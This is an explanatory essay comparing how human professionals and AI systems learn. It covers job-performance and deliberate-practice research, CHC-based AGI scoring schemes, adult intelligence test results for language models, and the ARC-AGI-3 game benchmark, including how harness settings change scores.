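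He then made a second correction, for *range restriction*. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its workers differ little in ability, and the correlation among them will be lower than among all applicants. This raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.51. But most of the studies had tested people who already had jobs, and their employers had not used the test to hire them. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the employers' own selection methods would have had to correlate at least 0.80 with the test to narrow the range as much as Hunter assumed. The highest correlations they could find between different methods were around 0.50, so they dropped the second correction. They also added later American and European studies, and arrived at an estimate of 0.31.

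*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and obtained an even lower corrected validity of 0.22. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that the scores account for, which is 26% under the old estimate, 10% under the revised one and 5% in the recent data.

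*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that dispute the revision. Some critics object that Sackett's team did not account for job complexity. An average over all kinds of work may understate how much ability matters in professions such as medicine or tax law. The studies also compare people who already do the same job, so they don't show how someone of much lower ability would have coped. Performance ratings don't measure how quickly anyone learned, either.

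Job knowledge tests had a validity of 0.40 in Sackett and colleagues' revision, higher than that of general ability tests. If a cognitive test score predicts so little about a person's work, a machine's score on the same test is weak evidence that it could do the job.

### How much practice explains

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that practice matters far more than talent. In 1993 he and two colleagues reported that the best young violinists at an academy had averaged about 10,000 hours of solitary practice, thousands more than weaker players. Ericsson (2016) defines *deliberate practice* as individual training on tasks a teacher selects, with a clear goal and immediate feedback.

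Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, pooled the research to see how much of the difference between people this practice explains. They later corrected their figures, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the new ones:

| Field | Share explained, 2014 | Share explained, corrected |
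|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |

Over all 88 studies, the corrected share was 14%.

The percentages describe differences *between* people, so the last row doesn't show that professionals can do without practice. If every resident at a hospital has treated patients for 9,000 hours, those hours can't explain why some are better doctors than others, even if none of them could have become a doctor without them. Hambrick and colleagues accept that practice can transform an individual. After more than 200 hours of training, one college student went from memorising 7 random digits to memorising 79.

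People also need very different amounts of practice to reach the same level. In a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, those who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. Anyone who claims that a machine learned chess or tax law "faster than a human" should therefore give the range of human learning times as well as the average.

Ericsson rejected this line of research. He objected that a follow-up study of sport counted virtually any activity connected with a sport as practice, including competitions and watching games on television. Hambrick and colleagues replied that he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the original analysis, including some of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for his view. That inconsistency damages his case that practice explains most of the differences in skill. His distinction between kinds of practice is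 still sensible, since an hour with a teacher who corrects each mistake is probably worth more than an hour of repetition, and counting total hours misses that difference.

### Tacit knowledge

Some of what residents learn from patients is *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but can't put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first could not say.

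The researchers then questioned the nurses closely about particular babies and worked out from their answers which signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, researchers turned them into a course for new nurses.

Before that study, a system that had read every medical textbook would have lacked some of the nurses' knowledge, and information about adults could have misled it. Afterwards, it could have learned the signs by reading about them. A machine that learns from text can therefore acquire tacit knowledge once someone has extracted it and written it down. Otherwise, the machine would have to find the patterns as the nurses did, from many cases whose outcomes it eventually learned.

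Experienced fire commanders have knowledge of this kind too. Klein found that they usually thought of only one course of action in a fire, though he had expected them to choose between two. They recognised the situation as similar to others, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. A trainee can memorise the rules for fighting fires in a few weeks and still lack the store of cases that makes this possible.

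### When intuition becomes reliable

Long experience does not always produce such skill. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who studied how experts get things right, expected to disagree about when to trust it. They ended up agreeing on two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that really are connected with what happens next.
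- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

A burning building usually meets the requirement for regularity, because it is likely to show signs that it is about to collapse. The price of an individual share does not, because it would already reflect any public information that could predict a change. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

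Skill can also vary within a single job. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is typical. They add that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, since people often can't tell whether an intuition comes from skill.

A tax adviser also gets faster feedback on some judgments than on others. Her supervisor can correct a misclassified item of income the same afternoon, but she may not learn for years, if ever, that she misjudged how the tax office would treat an unusual arrangement. Practice should therefore improve her classifications faster than her predictions about enforcement, and the same should be true of an AI that learns from the same cases.

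Matching a specialist is also a low standard in some tasks. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with the results of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. When the true outcome is known, an examiner should compare the machine's answers with it as well as with an expert's opinion.

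### What a test of learning should record

The research on people suggests six quantities that anyone testing whether an AI has learned a profession should report:

| Quantity | For a US family doctor | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | A first degree and an entrance exam | Its score in the field before it studies, and what its training data contained about the field |
| Study material | About 5,700 hours of lectures and reading | Every text, worked case and record that it receives |
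| Practice | 15,000–16,000 clinical hours, with perhaps 9,000 patient encounters in residency | Attempts by all copies together, and computing time |
| Supervision | From a doctor in the room to a later review | The number and detail of corrections, and the hours people spend on them |
| Final standard | A licensing exam, and supervisors' judgement of clinical work | The profession's standard, on unfamiliar cases of every main type |
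| Retention | Competence that lasts into later practice | A second test after a delay, and another after it has studied a different field |

Starting knowledge is likely to be the hardest of these to establish for a language model, because a high score after a week's study could come mostly from pre-training. Testing the model before the week of study shows some of what it already knew, but misses knowledge that it uses only when the study material prompts it.

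Retention has to be tested carefully because a harness can give the model its notes again. The examiner should state whether notes were available in the second test and how many there were. Banning them would be unfair, since people may consult their notes too, but a model that has to reread an entire course before each patient has not acquired the skill in the way a doctor has.

### Where human figures do not transfer

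A language model can read in minutes what takes a student weeks, so the 5,700 hours of lectures and reading are not a useful lower limit on the time a machine would need. However, reading quickly does not guarantee that the model can apply what it has read.

An AI could get through practice cases faster than a person by running many copies at once. A resident handles 9,000 patient encounters one after another over three years, while 100 copies of a model could handle 90 each and finish far sooner. The copies would still need 9,000 cases between them, so their sample efficiency would be no better than hers. If an examiner reported only the elapsed time, the model would look like a much quicker learner.

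Those cases help every copy only if developers can pool what the copies have learned, as Patel imagined, by collecting their notes or by training a single set of weights on their records. Pooling would also spread mistakes. If one resident learns a false sign of infection, her colleagues may catch the error, but copies that share the lesson would all make it.

Some delays would remain no matter how many copies of the AI were running. If a drug's side effects take six months to appear, every copy has to wait six months to find out whether it prescribed well, unless records of earlier patients already contain the answer. Supervisors' time is also limited. If experienced doctors have to review all 9,000 cases, splitting the cases among 100 copies doesn't save them any work.

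## Cognitive tests that compare AI with educated adults

Training records show how much study and practice a graduate needs, but not how much general ability she starts with. Psychologists measure general ability in people with batteries of short tests, and AI researchers have begun to adapt these tests for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the results into a single score, while a group at Google DeepMind prefers a profile of results with no overall score.

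### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People with large vocabularies also tend to read well and, to a lesser degree, to be good at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists study such correlations with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. They infer that the tests in each group draw on a shared ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines about a century of this work.

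*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory's three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

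### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

To count as AGI under *A Definition of AGI*, a system needs at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and at least as much skill in each. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the current form of the CHC theory. They chose ten abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of the total, so that a system with 100% is an AGI. They left out six other domains, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes as sensory, motor or specific to a field. They then scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

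| Ability | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | School-leaving exams in chemistry or history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Proofreading a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Competition algebra, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding digits, sounds or images in mind and rearranging them | 2% | 4% |
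| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotating shapes mentally, drawing a diagram | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, comparing musical notes | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

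GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Speed and the two long-term memory abilities did not improve.

Most of the points are awarded for passing a threshold, so GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it has 57% of an adult's ability. A system gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two Advanced Placement exams (which American pupils take for college credit), and knowing more science earns no extra points. The induction test uses pattern-completion puzzles called Raven's matrices. A result below the human median earns no points, one from the median up to the 90th percentile earns half of them, and anything higher earns them all.

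Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supplying a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and the researchers expect different graders to get somewhat different totals. GPT-5 scored 58% in an earlier version of their paper.

The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, although developers had released several newer models by then. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also uses the published 2025 figures. These figures are not a reliable guide to current systems, because scores can change from one model to the next, as the reasoning score did when it rose from 0% for GPT-4 to 7% for GPT-5.

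### Why long-term memory storage scored zero

Of the ten points for storage, four are for linking things together, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for remembering things word for word. The examiner presents the material in one session and asks about it in a new one, after the system has had the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. The system may not use external tools such as internet search.

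In one task, the examiner teaches the system a multi-step procedure for cleaning a certain type of dataset, and a week later simply asks it to clean one. Other tasks require it to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, reproduce a phone number, or keep following a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 got no points for any of this. Their weights are frozen and each session starts with an empty context, so they keep nothing from earlier sessions unless a harness stores it. The tasks themselves are not hard for the models, since both got full marks for working memory in text, which includes repeating and rearranging short lists within a single session.

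Retrieval is a separate ability in this scheme, and covers how well a system can access the knowledge it already has. GPT-5 earned four of the six points for producing words and ideas quickly, but none of the four for not inventing facts. To earn those four, it needed to give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA set, without searching the internet.

### Whether strengths can offset gaps

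On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

The two averages also respond differently to improvement. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 57.1 and the geometric mean from 0 to about 39. If the score rose to 30, the arithmetic mean would be 60 and the geometric mean 54.

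Choosing an average therefore means deciding how far strengths may make up for gaps. With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in mathematics are worth as much as ten in memory. Fourati objects that abilities depend on each other: reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable storage. A system that completely lacks one of them should not, in his view, get credit for being general because it is excellent at something else. He proposes a family of averages that includes both of the above:

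M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p nears 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7%, and GPT-5 scores 24% using the earlier set of scores that added up to 58%.

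These results depend on the number Fourati substitutes for a score of zero. A score of exactly zero would make the formula break down or return zero for much of the range, so he uses one millionth of full marks instead. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than 0. With one billionth, the same test results would give about 8%.

He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model reached about 18% and 10%. This similarity is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and the scores of a handful of models could match by chance.

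Hendrycks and colleagues already accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and be severely limited by a kind of "amnesia", so they recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total. The remaining disagreement is about which single number to publish, and no formula suits every purpose. Both averages would penalise a tax adviser equally for having no ear for music and for forgetting every client overnight, though only the second would stop her doing her job.

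### DeepMind's profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid a total altogether. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- **Basic faculties:** perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.
- **Composite faculties:** problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones.

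The protocol has three stages. Evaluators give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the AI outperformed on each faculty.

Evaluators should keep the tasks private, or *held out*, so that no developer can train a model on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Evaluators should also test each faculty in several formats, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions because of their format rather than the ability they are meant to test.

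Giving every test to the same group of people would fix a weakness of the earlier score. Hendrycks and colleagues take their thresholds from many tests, each with its own comparison group, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people. A common sample would show how individual educated adults perform on all the tests. They might well score below 100% on the Hendrycks scale, which requires competition algebra and multivariable calculus.

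Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. That understates how demanding the standard is, because many people with good overall ability are below the median on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but still well under half.

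Burnell and colleagues illustrate the protocol with three hypothetical systems and do not score a real one. They say the available tests for metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning have large gaps, which they are working with academics to fill. The lack of good tests of learning is the most serious gap for the graduate baseline.

They do say that such tests should cover a system's ability to form concepts, associate things that occur together, learn from rewards and punishments, learn by watching others, acquire skills through practice, and learn new language, including programming languages. They note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that a robust system should also retain what it learns over time.

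They distinguish learning from memory by how each fails. A system has a learning problem if it can recall old knowledge but can't update it, and a memory problem if it takes in something new but later loses it. Testing the system on the new tax code the day it finishes studying, and again a month later, could help tell the two apart. Wrong answers on the first test would suggest a learning problem, while errors that appear only on the second would suggest a memory problem.

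### Uneven results on an adult intelligence test

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing such a profile for real systems. Isaac Galatzer-Levy also co-wrote the DeepMind framework. His team first adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults, for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared the results with human norms. The adapted test omitted subtests that require drawing or handling objects, so it could not measure processing speed.

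The models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, all but one scored below the 1st percentile. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at the 10th percentile on perceptual reasoning and the 99.9th on verbal comprehension, a gap that few people have.

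The Wechsler tests and the Hendrycks scale use "working memory" to mean different things, which may explain why the Wechsler score is high while GPT-4 got only two points out of ten on the Hendrycks scale. The Wechsler tasks use digits, letters and arithmetic, while Hendrycks and colleagues award eight of the ten points for remembering sounds and images and for linking different kinds of material. Comparing the scores therefore requires knowing the tasks behind them.

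Because so many results were at the top or bottom of the human range, the Wechsler test could not show whether newer models were improving. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built a harder test, the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 new questions in nine subtests. For example, its sequences go up to 1,600 items, while the Wechsler test stops at nine digits.

Researchers tested six of Google's Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for 1.5 Flash. If 1.5 Flash had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, 3.1 Pro would have about a 98% chance.

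The most informative comparison used algebra problems about balanced scales, with one version describing the scales in words and the other showing them in pictures. Both versions required the same mathematics. Performance rapidly approached mastery on the written version but improved much more slowly on the picture version. It hardly improved on the task of finding the missing part of an image.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limitation in how the models are built, but accept that a shortage of suitable images in the training data could also be the cause. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They scaled the AIQ results against other models rather than against people, so the results don't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 compares with educated adults.

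### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Intelligence tests are useful for people partly because a short test predicts performance on tasks it doesn't include. Mitchell's warning about bar exams applies here too, because a machine that solves the same puzzles in a different way may lack the other abilities that people who solve them usually have. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the argument over whether language models have general intelligence has divided researchers along much the same lines as the older argument over *g* in people.

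The two versions of the algebra test show that the concern is justified. If both measured only quantitative reasoning, a model should do about equally well on them. But the picture version also tests how well the model reads images, so a low score could come from a weakness in either skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that fluid reasoning predicts other abilities in people but may not do so in AI, so they treat a result on Raven's matrices as evidence about abstract reasoning alone. They also present these puzzles in both words and pictures. These choices make each score easier to interpret, but limiting a result to one ability gives up much of what made intelligence tests valuable, because each additional ability then needs its own test.

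Burnell and colleagues list the same problem among the sources of uncertainty in their profiles. They expect a weakness in any faculty to cause trouble in practice, so that a system that can't plan, for example, would struggle with long tasks. But they say researchers haven't yet demonstrated these links. Even among people, general ability tests predict job performance less well than psychologists had long believed.

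Contamination is a problem for any battery that uses published questions. Many of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are public datasets or past exams, and they acknowledge that companies sometimes train on questions very similar to those in a test. Their remedy is to reword the questions or write similar ones, and they keep two sets of matrices private. Rewording catches a model that has memorised an answer, but is less likely to catch one that has practised thousands of puzzles of the same type, as Sutskever's first student did. A human test-taker with that much practice would not be a fair comparison either.

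### How weights and notes change the result

Hendrycks and colleagues defend giving each ability 10% as neutral, since nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also draws on the CHC theory, bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement and half on the average of several cognitive abilities. A system with perfect cognitive marks and a zero for sensing and movement would get 50%. The Hendrycks scale tests vision and hearing but not touch or motor skills, so a system that lacked only those two could still score 100%.

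Equal weights for the ten broad abilities also hide large differences within them. The tasks most like learning a new tax code are these:

- noticing that a sorting rule has changed without warning and finding the new one
- applying a correction a week later without a reminder
- carrying out a new procedure a week after learning it

Each is worth only 1%. A system could therefore fail all three and still score 97%. GPT-5 got nothing for any of them.

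External memory is the hardest case, because a model's score for storage can depend on what the examiner counts as part of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "contortion" for developers' use of very long contexts, or software that looks up documents, to make up for missing memory. They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. They add that looking up facts cannot replace a memory of one's own experience. They would prefer something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

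Burnell and colleagues ask how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism it uses. They would normally test a system with any built-in tools and give the human participants the same ones. But they concede that internet access would invalidate a test of what a system remembers about history.

So the same product could fail one test and pass the other. If it saved notes from each session and read them at the start of the next, it might recall the phone number and the data-cleaning procedure perfectly. The Hendrycks rules forbid "external tools" but don't specify whether a product's own notes count as external. They do allow search for questions about current affairs. If an examiner accepted the notes and GPT-5 passed every storage task with them, its total would rise by ten points, to 67%.

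Human advisers also rely on files, so the argument about scale is more serious than the objection to using notes at all. Saving a phone number is very little evidence that notes can hold the experience of several hundred tax returns.

### What a full score would imply about the new tax code

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It covers abilities that well-educated people often have and leaves out specialist know-how. They also say it does not directly predict automation or how widely businesses will adopt AI. A score of 100% therefore would not show that a system could do a tax adviser's job.

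DeepMind's taxonomy includes legal, financial and medical knowledge as part of memory. But its comparison group is the general adult population, and most adults know little tax law, so even a system at the 99th percentile might know less about tax than an ordinary tax adviser.

A full score would still be relevant to whether the system could *become* an adviser. It would show that the system rarely invents facts and can read a long document accurately, do the arithmetic, remember what it learned in earlier sessions, and drop a rule that no longer applies. One of the storage tasks checks whether a new fact about a user, such as a change of job, replaces the old information. The drilled system that kept returning to the old tax categories would probably fail tasks like these.

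However, the tasks are far less demanding than the job. Remembering a procedure with a few steps for a week is much easier than remembering a national tax code, and the lessons of several hundred cases, from March to June. Dropping a sorting rule that was correct a few minutes ago is also easier than dropping tax categories that appeared in millions of training documents. The battery also does not measure how quickly a system improves with practice, so of two systems with full marks, one could need 50 corrected returns to reach a given standard and the other 50,000.

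A system also doesn't need a full score to learn tax law. It could lose every point for auditory processing and several for vision and still serve clients who write to it and send their documents as text. GPT-5's zeros for adaptation and storage are relevant to whether it could learn the field, unlike its missing points for rhythm and mental rotation. An examiner can find out how much those zeros matter only by giving a system something new to learn and counting how many attempts it takes.

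## Experiments with unfamiliar games

A direct way to test how well a system learns is to give it something new and measure how much practice it needs. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a series of tests that do this. They are based on his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knew (its *priors*) and how much practice it had (its *experience*). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition of AGI that follows from this: a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve.

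Suppose two trainees can complete the same tax return correctly, one after 20 practice returns and the other after 200. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. But we can infer very little about their intelligence if the first had already worked as an accountant for ten years.

Chollet's tests therefore use only *core knowledge*, the ideas nearly all children have by about age four. Examples are that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. In the first test, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles of the same kind.

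Training eventually made both tests less informative. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning.

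### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small, hand-designed video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

In one game, called ls20, the player moves a block through a maze while carrying a symbol that has to match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the game's levels build on each other. By the second level, the player has to rotate the symbol and refuel at stations that work only once. The third level adds a marker that changes the symbol's colour, and by the fifth, the marker that rotates the symbol is moving. A player who reached the second level by luck, without understanding the controls,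 will probably get stuck there.

The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games with each other, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, called *semi-private*, to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for a competition and guards them more closely. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules, so practising on the public games should help less.

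### The human baseline and the scoring formula

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public with varied occupations to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

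For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it describes only successful players. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but one would expect an average well below 100% when unfinished levels score zero.

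The score for a completed level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions that the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

| AI's actions | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The foundation's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. The last row is only an illustration, because official runs stop at five times the human action count. A system that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero.

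Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that completes only the first four levels, with twice the human number of actions, gets 25% of 10/15, or about 17%. Matching the human baseline on those four levels would get it 67%. Using fewer actions than that wouldn't raise the score, because a game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the completed levels. The final result is the average over all games.

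Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for hours between moves, or simulate thousands of them, without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, which is half of Chollet's definition, but not how much time or money it uses. It also can't show what priors the system brought from training.

### Scores from March to September 2026

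These are the best official scores on the semi-private games at each point:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Before 24 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

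The score for Opus 5 might understate its ability. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had little time and tested the model only at "high" reasoning effort, not at the maximum. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved. It now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules.

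People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

Since September, outside teams have reported several near-perfect scores, but on the public games and using their own software. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating such scores as progress towards AGI, because the public games are easier and the software's designers may have seen them. The public games are more useful for finding out why systems succeed or fail.

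### What each harness keeps between moves

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points although the weights were the same, so the difference comes from the harness.

Models such as Astra write private reasoning before they reply. The Standard harness keeps the visible reply, in which the model can leave itself notes, but discards the private reasoning after every move. It also drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold about 42 frames at most, and a single move sometimes produces several frames. On a long level, the model would no longer be able to see the earliest frames.

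The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer supplies. With Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation becomes too long, it applies *compaction*, which condenses earlier material rather than discarding it, so that the model can continue.

OpenAI had already tested these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. With preserved reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI found that under the official harness the model could see its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

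Astra's results at different settings support this explanation, with a complication:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More thinking mostly helps a great deal with the Standard harness, as one would expect if the model has to reconstruct its understanding each time, but it hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. But if Astra did no private reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, preserving that reasoning can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%, and compaction or a fuller history must have caused most of it. The published results don't separate these causes. Under the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because with none it did its thinking in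 the visible replies, which that harness keeps.

### Which harness is the fairer test

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness partly as a way to compare models. Every model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write down, so a difference in scores reflects the models. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

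The worry is that people will put their own intelligence into the harness. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. On a version of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Such a harness contains strategies that suit some games and not others, and the person who wrote them should get some of the credit for the score.

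OpenAI replies that its two settings contain no such strategies. It trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they have that access in ChatGPT and Codex. Testing them without it therefore creates conditions that few users will encounter. Chollet accepts much of this. According to the news site The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He admits that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

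Which score to use depends on the question. Measuring progress between models requires keeping the harness the same, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead. The Next Web later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. For comparison with the graduate baseline, the Provider Adapter seems the better test. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a system that lost its reasoning after every move would be a poor match for them.

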